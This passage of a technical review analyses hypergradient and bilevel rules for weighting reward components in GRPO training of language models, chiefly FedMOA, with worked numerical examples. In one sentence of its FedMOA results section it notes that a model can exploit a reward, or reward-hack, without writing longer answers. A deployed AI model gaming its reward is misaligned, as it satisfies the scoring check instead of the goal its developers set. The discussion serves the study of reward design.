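$$\frac{\partial F(\theta^+)}{\partial w_k}=\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j\,\nabla J_j(\theta^+)\cdot g_k(\theta),$$

so a component gains credit for raising its own score and for raising the others'. Here $v$ records what the developer wants, while $w$ determines which pushes the model receives on the way there. In the example, format gains weight although accuracy has three times its outer weight. Its gradient is the longest, and it agrees with the gradients of both other components. Lu and colleagues use a related signal in their gradient rule, which compares different components' gradients at the same step.

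If the outer weights are the same numbers as the reward weights and change with them, the derivative has an extra term:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_k}\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_jJ_j(\theta^+)=J_k(\theta^+)+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j\,\nabla J_j(\theta^+)\cdot g_k(\theta).$$

The new term is component $k$'s entire average score. The other term is about the size of the improvement from a single training step, which is usually tiny in a run of several hundred steps. The new term therefore dominates, and weight moves to whichever component already scores highest. A format reward would gain weight because it is saturated. Adding 1 to every format score would increase its weight further, although GRPO's advantages would not change. Fixing the outer weights, as Xu and colleagues fixed their reference setting, removes the new term.

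### Comparing a component only with itself

In the last row of the table, the outer objective for each weight is the score of its own component. The derivative becomes $\alpha\,g_k(\theta^+)\cdot g_k(\theta)$, which compares the component's gradient with its previous one. Wang and colleagues base their rule on this inner product, by analogy with the formula for learning rates.

The analogy fails when there are several rewards. In hypergradient descent, the parameter updates and the learning rate are both meant to reduce the same loss, so agreement between successive gradients means that a longer step would have reduced that loss further. With separate reward components, agreement shows only that a component's gradient still points in a consistent direction. The calculation does not identify the primary objective. In the example, brevity opposes accuracy, yet its value of 0.013 is higher than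 accuracy's 0.010, and accuracy loses more weight than any other component.

Without noise and with small steps, the inner product of a component's current and previous gradients is close to the squared length of the previous one. The rule then mostly measures gradient size, which does not show how much the component can still improve. A negative value may mean that the component has overshot its own best point, or that the other components have moved the shared parameters and reversed its gradient.

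Restoring the reference to accuracy would take little extra computation, because a rule of this kind already computes accuracy's new gradient and stores every component's previous one. With accuracy as the outer objective, the hypergradient for component $k$ is, apart from the factor $\alpha$, the inner product of accuracy's new gradient with component $k$'s old one.

### Noise, horizon and cost

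Both gradients are estimated from a limited number of responses. Using the same responses for both creates a bias, because the two estimates then share the same noise, and the product of that noise with itself does not average out to zero. Suppose the noise has 100 times the squared length of the true accuracy gradient. Accuracy's inner product with itself would then be 101 times its true value on average, and accuracy would appear to be the best use of weight even if it were not. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns a coefficient while training agents on stored data, avoids this bias by using one minibatch for the update and another for the outer loss.

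Separate batches remove the bias but leave the estimate noisy. If noise of the same size were spread evenly over 1,000 directions in parameter space, the standard deviation of the inner product would be about 3.2 times its mean. Averaging over about 40 steps would reduce the standard deviation to half the mean, but the true value may change during those steps, so a rule has to balance noise against delay.

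GRPO's normalisation adds a further approximation. *GradAlign* (2026) chooses training problems using the same kind of inner product, between a candidate problem's gradient and the gradient on a validation set. For rewards of 0 or 1, it shows that normalisation changes the length of a problem's expected gradient but not its direction, and it gives a counterexample for graded rewards. It therefore compares only the angle between gradients. Using this comparison for reward weights, with accuracy as $F$, would give accuracy a value close to 1, the maximum, so no auxiliary reward could exceed it by having a longer gradient.

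The hypergradient is least informative when accuracy is very low. If every response to every problem in the batch is wrong, the estimated accuracy gradient is zero, so the derivative for every weight is also zero. Developers often add auxiliary rewards to get a model through this stage.

Looking one step ahead also undervalues rewards that help later. A reward for checking intermediate results might lengthen answers for a hundred steps before it improves accuracy, and until then its derivative could be zero or negative. The alternative is to judge weights by the model they eventually produce. This is a bilevel problem, in which an inner optimisation trains the model under given weights and an outer one chooses them. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of GRPO settings, including reward weights, as a bilevel problem and notes that ordinary black-box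 search can handle the outer optimisation. Such a search accounts for delayed effects, but it needs a training run, or much of one, for every setting it tries.

A direct calculation of the hypergradient needs a backward pass through the model for each component and another for $F$. A component's gradient, though, is only a sum over responses of its advantage times the gradient of the log-probability:

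$$\nabla F(\theta^+)\cdot g_k(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_{k,i}\,\big[\nabla F(\theta^+)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term is one number per response and is the same for every reward component. A Jacobian-vector product, which computes how all of a model's outputs change when its parameters move in one direction, can produce these numbers together. Once they are known, adding a reward component takes almost no extra computation.

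### A one-step hypergradient in language-model training

*Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation, but its weights apply to individual tokens, not reward components. The method trains a small student model with guidance from a stronger teacher, which rates every token the student writes. Each weight determines how closely the student follows the teacher on one token, and a negative weight moves the student away from the teacher.

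At each iteration, the method takes a temporary training step with the same starting weight on every token. It samples new answers from the temporarily updated student and uses GRPO advantages to estimate the gradient of the task reward. It then uses that gradient to compute the derivative of the task reward with respect to each token's weight. It discards the temporary step, trains the original student with the adjusted weights, and resets the weights for the next batch. Chen and colleagues also differentiate through AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the simple formula with a single learning rate does not describe the actual step.

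The method generates twice as many responses per step as ordinary distillation, so Chen and colleagues compared 100 of its steps with 200 steps of the alternatives. This equalizes the number of responses but not the total computation, because the method must also compute the hypergradient. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 6.5 percentage points above the strongest baseline for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, and 2.5 points above it for one with 4 billion. On a coding benchmark, the gains were 8.7 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 6.4 for a 7-billion-parameter student from another model family.

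A variant that requires less compute measures the reward gradient before the update, reuses the same responses, and ignores AdamW's rescaling. It did better than the full method on the 4-billion-parameter student, with a gain of 3.55 points, so the look-ahead and the separate batch were evidently not essential there. They may matter more for reward weights. A token's weight lasts for one update in this method, while a reward weight persists, so bias in its estimate can build up over many steps. The bias is also largest when a reward's gradient is paired with itself, which happens with reward components but not when a reward gradient is paired with a teacher's signal.

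### Bilevel methods that learn reward weights

*MAESTRO* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents what is probably the best-tested bilevel method for reward weights in language models. The method trains a small additional network, the Conductor, which chooses which of five rewards to emphasise based on the model's internal representation of a prompt and response. The rewards cover reasoning (measured by perplexity, or how predictable the text is), format, variety of wording, length and a learned preference score.

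The Conductor chooses an emphasis separately for each response in a group. GRPO then trains the language model on the resulting scores, and the Conductor learns from the advantages. If a response had a positive advantage, the emphasis chosen for it becomes more likely. This avoids differentiating through the model's update. *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026), which has a separate agent choose the weights, points out that meta-gradient and bilevel methods typically need a differentiable inner learner.

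Zhao and colleagues compared the Conductor with equal weights and with random weights for each response, using the same five rewards. An outside language model judged the answers by a majority of three votes, and the figures are its preference percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: equal | Random | MAESTRO | Llama-3.1-8B: equal | Random | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Reasoning | 47.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 | 9.9 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
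| GeneralThoughts (reasoning) | 66.9 | 35.7 | 68.1 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 34.9 |
| WebInstruct (reasoning) | 34.9 | 40.1 | 43.5 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
| SS-GEN (story writing) | 90.6 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 58.9 | 51.2 | 60.4 |
| ToMBench (social reasoning) | 38.3 | 65.3 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 43.0 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 44.5 |
| OPUS-Books (translation) | 11.0 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

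MAESTRO came first in every comparison, beating the better of the two alternatives by 0.8 to 6.5 points. The consistency is impressive, but some of the comparisons are hard to interpret. On Qwen3-8B, random weights beat equal weights by 27 points on ToMBench and lost to them by 31 on GeneralThoughts. Such large swings between two uninformed weightings suggest that individual runs can go badly wrong. With the same model, a single reward for low entropy, which favours confident and predictable text, came within 0.1 points of MAESTRO on WebInstruct and GeneralThoughts. There was also no comparison with tuned fixed weights, so the gains may come from finding better weights and not from changing them during training. Training took only 4% longer on WebInstruct and 7% longer on ToMBench, and it took 20% less time on SS-GEN, where the model wrote shorter stories.

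The Conductor's outer objective is the advantage under its own weights, which resembles the weighted sum with varying outer weights. Zhao and colleagues considered the risk that the Conductor would emphasise rewards on which the model already scores well. They argue that GRPO prevents this, because advantages within a group average zero and an easy reward that every response satisfies creates no advantage.

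That argument works only if all the responses in a group have the same weights. Suppose four identical responses each score 1 for format and 0.4 for preference. The Conductor gives format a weight of 0.8 and preference 0.2 for two of them, and reverses the weights for the other two. The weighted scores are 0.88 and 0.52, so the advantages are 1 and −1, and the Conductor learns to emphasise format even though the responses are identical. Its learned weights favoured variety of wording on SS-GEN and the reasoning reward on WebInstruct. Zhao and colleagues interpret these choices as suited to the tasks, and the outside judge's verdicts support them, but high average scores on those rewards could have produced the same pattern.

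They also tried training the Conductor by backpropagating directly through GRPO. Scores fell from 53.2 to 50.0 on Natural Reasoning, from 71.9 to 68.5 on ToMBench, and from 92.5 to 80.7 on SS-GEN, where equal weights had reached 90.6. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in individual updates, which the Conductor normally averages out by learning from stored advantages at intervals. The result is a reason for caution about gradient-based weighting in general, but it is weaker evidence against the one-step hypergradient, which would measure a fixed outer objective after the update.

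In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also describe their method as bilevel, but it does not differentiate through an update either. A network outputs preference weights for each prompt, and the language model receives them as an additional input. The network is then trained with the language model frozen, partly on the probability the model assigns to its own best responses under those weights. The rest of the training signal is a target that gives each component a share proportional to $\exp(r_k/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the shares differ, so the component with the highest score gets the largest share. This target is reasonable for an input that describes the trade-off a response has made, but using it to set reward weights would move weight towards saturated components.

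## FedMOA, a hypergradient rule tested on language models

Few published experiments use hypergradients to set reward weights for language models. The main one is FedMOA, which Wang and colleagues released in February 2026. It uses the rule that compares each component's gradient only with that component's previous gradient. They tested it in federated training, where a server sends the current model to several clients, such as hospitals or phones, and each client trains its copy on data that it does not share. The clients send back their updated models, and the server averages them to get the starting model for the next round.

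GRPO suits such clients because it uses less memory, since it needs no critic. FedMOA adds two rules to federated GRPO. One runs on each client and adjusts that client's reward weights, and the other runs on the server and sets how much each client's model counts in the average. The main results combine the effects of both rules, and only a small ablation, which switches off parts of the method, begins to separate them.

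### The client's rule

A client samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores them on each of its reward components. It computes one gradient per component at a hidden layer, one of the layers between the model's input and output. It then takes the inner product of each gradient with the same component's gradient from the previous step, multiplies the result by 0.01, and adds it to that component's weight. Finally, it projects the weights back onto the simplex. With $h_{k,t}$ for component $k$'s hidden-layer gradient at step $t$, and $\Pi_\Delta$ for the projection, the rule is

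$$w_{t+1}=\Pi_\Delta\big(w_t+0.01\,c_t\big),\qquad c_{k,t}=h_{k,t}\cdot h_{k,t-1}.$$

Suppose accuracy, format and tag count each have a weight of 1/3, and the inner products of their successive gradients are 6, 2 and −1. The additions bring the weights to 0.393, 0.353 and 0.323, which sum to 1.07. Projection then moves them to the nearest point on the simplex by subtracting 0.023 from each, which gives 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Format loses a little weight even though its inner product is positive, because it is below the average of the three.

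Using gradients at a hidden layer saves computation, because backpropagation runs from the output towards the input and a client that needs a gradient only at a late layer can stop there. But Wang and colleagues do not explain how they compare hidden-layer gradients from different batches, and "gradient at a hidden layer" can mean two things.

It may be the gradient with respect to that layer's parameters. The layer has the same set of parameters at every step, so the inner product is well defined. In that case, the inner product is one part of the full hypergradient, which sums the products over all the model's parameters, and its sign may differ from that of the full sum.

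It may instead be the gradient with respect to the layer's activations, the numbers the layer outputs for each token. The next batch has different prompts and responses of different lengths, so the entries of its gradient do not correspond to those from the previous batch. A client could average over tokens to get vectors of equal length, but their inner product would no longer be a derivative with respect to a reward weight. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to choose between these readings, and the choice could change which components gain weight.

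The effect of the 0.01 step size also depends on the scale of the gradients, unless the client rescales them first. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so if both gradients have length 0.1, one step adds at most 0.0001 to a weight before projection, and a hundred steps in perfect agreement add 0.01. If both have length 10, a single step can add 1, enough to put all the weight on one component. The weights in FedMOA's experiments changed visibly but gradually, so 0.01 evidently suited those gradients, but a different model or layer might need another value.

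### The server's rule

FedMOA's server gives more influence to clients with smaller accuracy weights. Wang and colleagues interpret a small accuracy weight as a sign that accuracy has converged on that client, so its model should be good. The server also takes the clients' tasks into account, but the ablation tests only the part that depends on accuracy.

When format saturates on a client, the client's rule moves weight to accuracy, as Wang and colleagues intended, but this rule then makes the server count that client's model for less. A small accuracy weight is also ambiguous, since accuracy gradients are weak both for a client that has mastered its problems and for one that gets almost all of them wrong.

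Comparing weights is even harder when clients use different numbers of rewards. With equal starting weights, a client with three rewards puts 1/3 on accuracy, and a client with two puts 1/2. Unless the server corrects for this, it will favour the client with more auxiliary rewards before either has trained.

In *Fed-GRPO*, a later paper on federated GRPO, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) weight each client by the standard deviation of its rewards, reasoning that a nearly saturated client has little left to contribute. They split the MATH problems among five clients by difficulty and found that this standard deviation varied up to fourfold between clients in the same round. A client with easy problems kept a high average reward but added little to the shared model. Their rule reduces such a client's influence, whereas FedMOA's rule would increase it if the client's accuracy weight had fallen.

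*FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a third criterion, each client's improvement over its own recent average. The paper's bound on how closely training approaches a solution includes an error that never disappears and that grows exponentially as the server concentrates its weighting on fewer clients.

All three rules beat plain averaging in their own experiments. FedMOA's server rule came with a gain of 1.4 percentage points on MATH with different data and rewards. Guo and colleagues' rule raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 points, and accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test by 1.9. FGRPO's rule gained 1.2 points on a set of reasoning problems with images. Rules that favour opposite kinds of client may each suit their own setting. But such similar gains are weak evidence for FedMOA's interpretation of the accuracy weight.

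### Experiments and results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 10 or 15 clients and three rounds of averaging. They compared FedMOA with GRPO on each client followed by ordinary federated averaging, a baseline that they call FedGRPO. (It is not the similarly named method of Guo and colleagues.)

The clients' data could be alike or different, and so could their rewards. Every client had the same accuracy reward, and only the auxiliary rewards varied. For mathematics, one group of clients had rewards for accuracy, format and the number of required tags, a second had rewards for only accuracy and format, and a third had rewards for only accuracy and tags. For code, every client had rewards for accuracy and code format, plus a third reward for tags, for length or against repetition.

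The table gives the accuracy of the server's averaged model. MATH contains competition problems and HumanEval contains 164 short programming problems.

| Test | Clients' data and rewards | FedGRPO | FedMOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Both identical | 64.5% | 66.9% |
| MATH | Both different | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| HumanEval | Both different | 50.61% | 52.44% |

On GSM8K, when clients had similar data but different rewards, FedMOA reached 74.9%, about two points above the baseline. When both data and rewards differed, FedMOA also raised the average accuracy of the clients' own models, before averaging, from 58.74% to 59.99% on MATH and from 45.73% to 49.02% on HumanEval. Averaging the models affected accuracy more than the choice of method did, as the server's model was between three and five points more accurate than the average client in these experiments.

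Wang and colleagues present FedMOA as most useful when clients differ. The MATH results do not support this, since the gain was 2.4 points with identical clients and 2.2 with different ones. When clients have the same data and rewards, the server's rule can respond only to random differences between them. Either the adaptive weights help about as much when clients are identical, or differences of around two points can arise by chance.

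The difference on HumanEval may well be due to chance. The two accuracies correspond to 83 and 86 solved problems out of 164, and a single accuracy near 50% on that many problems has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The larger gain in the clients' average, 3.3 points, is somewhat stronger evidence because it covers several models, but all of them were tested on the same problems and started each round from the same parameters.

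The baseline is also fairly weak. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, clients that trained alone averaged 37.5% on five benchmarks, while federated averaging weighted by each client's dataset size reached 37.1%. With a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, averaging reached 65.7% and training alone 64.4%. A method that beats plain averaging may therefore still do no better than training alone.

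### How the weights moved

Wang and colleagues plotted the reward weights during training on GSM8K. With identical clients, the accuracy weight rose gradually within each round, while the weights on format and tag count fell or levelled off after those rewards saturated. The accuracy weight rose more slowly in later rounds. Each client reset its weights at the start of a round, so adjustments did not carry over from one round to the next. When data and rewards differed between clients, the weights fluctuated much more.

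The rule's designers wanted this behaviour, and it happened even though the client had no information that accuracy was the primary objective or that format was near its maximum. The likely cause is the size of the gradients. As a reward saturates, its average update shrinks, to about a quarter in the earlier example of a success rate rising from 50% to 95%. The rule uses the inner product of two successive gradients, which shrinks to about one fifteenth if their directions agree as well as before. Accuracy is still improving and has many mixed groups, so it then has the largest inner product and gains weight from the other components.

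The same mechanism can explain why the accuracy weight rose more slowly in later rounds. As the model solves more of its training problems, accuracy's gradients shrink too, so the weight would rise more slowly even if the balance were still poor. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the weights were converging to a balanced setting. The curves cannot show where the weights would settle in a longer run, because the weights restart every round.

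The early saturation of format and tag count on MATH, with or without FedMOA, also fits this account. Accuracy rose more smoothly under FedMOA than under the baseline, especially when clients had different rewards, and responses did not get longer. Wang and colleagues take the stable length as evidence that the model was not inflating its score through verbosity or reward hacking. It is evidence against verbosity but does not rule out reward hacking, because a model can exploit a reward without writing more.

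### The ablation

The ablation used MATH with different data and rewards. Its three runs show the server's rule without adaptive weights, and then with them.

| Server rule | Adaptive weights | Accuracy, server's model | Accuracy, client average | Reward, server's model | Reward, client average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 62.6% | 58.74% | 0.775 | 0.760 |
| On | Off | 64.0% | 58.91% | 0.776 | 0.760 |
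| On | On | 64.8% | 59.99% | 0.827 | 0.761 |

The server's model gained 2.2 points, of which 1.4 appeared with the server's rule and 0.8 with the adaptive weights. The client average shows the opposite pattern, with a gain of 0.2 points from the server's rule and 1.1 from the adaptive weights. The weights act during each client's training, so one would expect this pattern if they helped, and it is probably the best evidence in the experiment that they did.

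The ablation has no run with adaptive weights and ordinary averaging. The server's rule uses the weights that the client's rule produces, so switching on adaptive weights changes both how each client trains and how much each client counts. The increase from 64.0% to 64.8% may therefore come partly from the server's rule working better, as well as from better training on the clients.

The same dependence makes the middle row hard to interpret. If the weights stay fixed, the accuracy weight carries no information about convergence, so a rule based on it could distinguish clients only by their initial weights. With equal initial weights, it would favour the clients that had three rewards. Alternatively, the clients may have continued to compute adaptive weights for the server without using them in training. Wang and colleagues don't specify which they did when they describe the ablation. If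 the weights were fixed, the 1.4 points would not be evidence about whether a small accuracy weight marks a good client.

The ablation also does not include tuned fixed weights. The adaptive method keeps the accuracy weight above its starting value for much of each round, so fixed weights that favoured accuracy from the start might have done just as well. A direct test would be to train again with the weights fixed at their averages from an adaptive run. If accuracy stayed at 64.8%, the benefit would have come from the values of the weights and not from changing them during training.

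Accuracy can explain little of the rise in reward from 0.776 to 0.827, which looks like the strongest result in the table. When the weights sum to one and no component exceeds 1, an increase of 0.8 percentage points in accuracy adds at most 0.008 to the total reward. If both figures describe the same responses, at least 0.043 of the increase came from something other than accuracy.

Better auxiliary scores could account for the rest. That would be a real improvement, but it fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' statement that the baseline often reached high auxiliary rewards at the expense of accuracy. Alternatively, the total may use different weights in the two runs. If the auxiliary rewards were at their maximum in both, accuracy's weight would have to fall from about 0.62 to 0.49 to produce the increase. A total calculated with changing weights can rise without any change in the model's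 behaviour, so separate scores for accuracy, format and tags would be more informative.

The client averages add to the doubt because adaptive weights act on the clients, yet the clients' average reward rose by only 0.001 while the server's rose by 0.051. It is unclear why adding these weights should improve the averaged model's reward but barely change the clients' rewards. Averaging can produce a model better than its parts, as the accuracy figures show, but the server's rule alone had raised accuracy without affecting reward.

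### Repeated runs and replications

The ablation has one result for each setting, with no standard deviation. Results vary between reinforcement learning runs because the random seed affects the order of the prompts and the responses the model samples. A difference of 0.8 points is within the range of such variation reported for other experiments.

Chen and colleagues, who used FGRPO on models of 3 to 11 billion parameters, report standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points for total accuracy on their reasoning problems. Their own server rule raised accuracy from 40.66% to 41.86%, each with a standard deviation of 1.21. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), on reinforcement learning for programming problems, reports standard deviations over three seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter model. If results generally vary more for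 smaller models, as that comparison suggests, those for FedMOA's 1.5-billion-parameter model could vary more than either. The tasks differ, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Evaluation also adds noise. If Wang and colleagues used all 5,000 problems in MATH's test set, the standard error of an accuracy near 64% would be about 0.7 points, and a difference of 0.8 points would be 40 problems. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this suggests. Small tests are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on competition tests of 30 or 40 problems. The models did not change between evaluations, so the variation came entirely from sampling their answers.

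The 2.2-point gain from the complete method is more convincing than the 0.8-point gain from adaptive weights, and FedMOA's lead on three benchmarks makes chance a less likely explanation. Running each row of the ablation with three to five seeds, and adding the missing run, would give a much better estimate of what the hypergradient rule contributes.

No independent replication of FedMOA appears to have been published by October 2026. Guo and colleagues compare their method with FGRPO, but they cite FedMOA only as related work and do not run it. Chen and colleagues compare FGRPO with three general federated methods, but not with FedMOA. Both groups trained with a single reward for a correct answer, so their experiments had no reward weights to adapt.

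## When the hypergradient rule moves weight off the primary objective

In FedMOA's reported curves, accuracy gained weight as the format and tag rewards saturated. The client's rule does not identify the primary objective, however, so it can also take weight away from accuracy. Wang and colleagues plotted the weights but not the inner products that determined their changes, so the worked examples below use invented numbers to show what the rule would do.

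### A positive signal can still cost weight

Call the inner product $c_k$ the component's signal. The client adds 0.01 times each signal to the corresponding weight and then projects the weights back onto the simplex. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, prove that the nearest valid point comes from shifting all the weights by the same amount and setting to zero any that would be negative. While no weight reaches zero, the shift is the average of the additions, so

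$$\Delta w_k=0.01\,(c_k-\bar c),\qquad \bar c=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}c_j.$$

Only the differences between signals affect the weights, because adding the same number to every entry of a vector leaves its projection onto the simplex unchanged (*The Projected Power Method*, 2016). A positive signal therefore does not guarantee that a component gains weight, although Wang and colleagues describe it as raising the component's weight.

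| Stage of training | Signals: accuracy, format, tags | Average | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 10, 6 | 6 | −0.04, +0.04, 0 |
| Format and tags saturated | 2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.012, −0.007, −0.005 |
| Format and tags saturated, accuracy gradients oscillating | −1, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.008, +0.003, +0.005 |

Accuracy has a signal of 2 both before and after the other rewards saturate, but its weight falls in one case and rises in the other. When accuracy's gradients oscillate, weight moves to two rewards from which the model can learn almost nothing more.

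If the early signals persisted, an accuracy weight that started at 1/3 would reach zero on the ninth step. Once the format and tags rewards had saturated, it would need about 28 steps to return to 1/3, because smaller signals would produce smaller corrections. The damage depends mostly on how long the auxiliary rewards take to saturate. With only five early steps, the accuracy weight would fall by 0.2 and take about 17 later steps to recover. In FedMOA's runs, the format and tags rewards rose almost immediately, which may be why the published curves show no such collapse. A slower auxiliary reward, like the clarity reward that Qwen3-8B took more than 240 steps to learn, could hold the accuracy weight at zero for much of a run. Extra weight on an auxiliary reward should partly offset this by making that reward saturate sooner.

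Wang and colleagues might accept an early shift towards format, since they describe FedMOA as guiding the model into a stable region before gradually emphasising accuracy. This order makes sense if the program that checks answers cannot find an answer that is badly formatted. But the rule does not ensure that accuracy keeps some weight in the meantime.

### Gradient length enters as a square

An inner product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the format gradient is twice as long as the accuracy gradient, and both are equally consistent from step to step, the format signal is four times as large. A format gradient only about 2.2 times as long is enough to produce the early signals of 10 and 2. With equal consistency, accuracy gains weight only if the squared length of its gradient exceeds the average squared length of the other components'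 gradients.

Some of that length may be unrelated to learning. If a client computes each component's gradient from unnormalised rewards, scoring format from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies its signal by 100. Normalising each component within the group removes the effect of the scoring range, but the signal still depends on how many groups are mixed. Suppose every prompt would contribute equally if its group were mixed, but only one group in five is mixed for accuracy. Accuracy's average gradient is then a fifth as long as it would be if every group were mixed, and its signal is one twenty-fifth as large.

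The safe step size for the weights also depends on the optimiser. When training on handwritten digits, Baydin and colleagues used a hypergradient step size of 0.001 with plain gradient descent and 0.0000001, ten thousand times smaller, with Adam. AdamW is derived from Adam.

### Four causes of a falling accuracy weight

Wang and colleagues interpret a small or negative signal as a sign that a component is close to convergence. Pflug proposed the same inner product as a convergence test for optimisation in 1983. Chee and Toulis (2017) explain the reasoning in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate*. Gradients from successive random samples point in roughly the same direction when the parameters are far from the optimum, but tend to point in opposing directions once the parameters are wandering close around it. Their version of the test keeps a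 running sum of the inner products and declares convergence if the sum is negative after an initial waiting period.

Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, confirm that the average inner product of consecutive gradients becomes negative near the optimum for a broad class of smooth, bowl-shaped losses. The true gradients before and after a step still agree on average, which contributes a positive term. But noise in one gradient pushes the parameters off course and the next gradient pulls them back, which contributes a negative term that is, to leading order, twice as large.

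These results concern a single loss that also drives all the updates. With several rewards, a similar expansion gives the average signal. Let $g_k$ be component $k$'s true gradient, $H_k$ the matrix of second derivatives of its average reward, $C_k$ the covariance of the noise in its gradient estimate, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. If the noise is uncorrelated between components and between steps, then for a small plain gradient step

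$$\mathbb{E}[c_k]\approx\|g_k\|^2+\alpha\,g_k^{\top}H_k\sum_{j}w_jg_j+\alpha\,w_k\,\mathrm{tr}(H_kC_k).$$

The first term is the squared gradient length. The second depends on how the whole update, including the other components' contributions, changed component $k$'s gradient. The third is the pull-back that Pesme and colleagues describe, which is negative near a maximum. With several rewards, this third term is multiplied by the component's own weight, so the signal of convergence that Pflug's test relies on weakens as a component loses weight.

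Accuracy's weight may fall because accuracy has converged. As the model comes to solve nearly all its training problems, accuracy's gradient shrinks and its signal approaches zero. But its weight falls quickly only if another component still has a large signal. With signals of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, for example, accuracy's weight falls by only 0.001 per step. Large auxiliary signals are typical of early training, so a steep fall in accuracy's weight is more likely to mean that the other rewards are improving quickly than that accuracy has converged.

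The early example, with signals of 2, 10 and 6, is a case of slow progress. The accuracy gradient is steady and useful but smaller than the others, because the gradients from different problems partly cancel when the client averages them.

Noise can also lower the weight, even when the average signal would raise it. The last two terms of the expansion are multiplied by the learning rate, which was 0.00002 in FedMOA. An adaptive optimiser may take larger steps than this figure suggests, but a negative signal on a single step is still more likely to come from noise than from overshooting. Suppose format and tags have saturated, and accuracy's signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6. The accuracy weight then rises by an average of 0.012 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the weight has about a 27% chance of being below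 its starting value after four steps, and about a 7% chance after 25.

The accuracy weight falls fastest when every response in a batch is wrong. Accuracy's gradient is then zero, and signals of 0, 10 and 6 reduce its weight by 0.053 per step. A weight that starts at 1/3 reaches zero on the seventh step. A higher accuracy weight would not help during those batches, since accuracy has no effect on the advantages in any group. The harm comes when the first correct answers appear, because accuracy then has no weight and the update reinforces those answers only where they also score better on format or tags.

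The accuracy signal is zero both when a model solves every problem and when it solves none. Slow progress or noise can also make it zero on a given step. The client already has most of the other measurements it would need to distinguish these four causes.

| Cause | Accuracy's signal | Measurement that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Close to zero | High average accuracy, with most groups all correct |
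| Slow early progress | Positive but below average | Accuracy well below its maximum and still rising |
| Noisy gradients | Changes sign from step to step | Gradients from two halves of the same batch barely agree |
| Every response fails | Zero | Accuracy close to zero, with hardly any mixed groups |

Comparing gradients from two halves of a batch is useful because both are computed at the same parameters. If the halves agree but successive gradients do not, the update has changed the direction that improves accuracy. If the halves also disagree, noise is enough to explain the disagreement between successive gradients. Chee and Toulis similarly distinguish their test, which uses successive parameter values, from gradient diversity, which compares gradients at one fixed point. Splitting the batch requires no new responses, though each half gives a noisier estimate than the full batch.

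Momentum makes the signal even harder to interpret. Optimisers such as AdamW move the parameters along a running average of past gradients, so the last step and the last gradient can point in different directions. *Understanding and Detecting Convergence for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2020) notes that it is then unclear which combination of the two to use in the inner product. For learning rates, Baydin and colleagues use the direction of the update. A rule for reward weights could do the same by keeping a separate running average for each component, though this would take more memory.

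### How the server can amplify the error

FedMOA's server treats a low accuracy weight as a sign of convergence, although the client's rule is meant to raise that weight as the auxiliary rewards saturate. The two are compatible if the weight rises early in a run and falls later. But a weight of 0.2 could then come from a client that has barely started or from one that has nearly finished, and the server cannot distinguish them.

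The server turns this ambiguous number into large differences in influence. It gives client $m$ a score of $s_m=1/(w_m+\varepsilon)$, where $w_m$ is the client's accuracy weight and $\varepsilon$ is 0.000001, and sets the client's share of the average to

$$\alpha_m=\frac{\exp(s_m)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)}.$$

Two clients with accuracy weights of 0.5 and 0.2 get scores of about 2 and 5. The exponential turns this difference of 3 into a ratio of about 20 to 1, so their shares are about 5% and 95%. In FedMOA's runs with different datasets, five clients trained on each dataset. If four of them had accuracy weights of 0.5 and the fifth had 0.2, the fifth client would make up 83% of that group's average.

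The early drift is enough to produce such differences. Four steps with signals of 2, 10 and 6 reduce a client's accuracy weight from 1/3 to 0.173. If that client is averaged with one whose accuracy weight is still 1/3, its model makes up 94% of the average. If its accuracy weight reaches zero, its score is one million and its model effectively replaces the others. A client whose problems are all too hard for it could therefore supply the whole group's model, although it has learned nothing about accuracy.

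Wang and colleagues' server also averages the reward weights that clients have in common, using the same shares, and sends the result back. For the clients at 0.5 and 0.2, the combined accuracy weight would be 0.21, compared with 0.35 under an equal average. If clients began the next round from this value, a mistaken drop in one client's accuracy weight would spread to the others. Wang and colleagues reset the weights between rounds in their experiments, which prevents this if the reset restores the original weights rather than the server's average.

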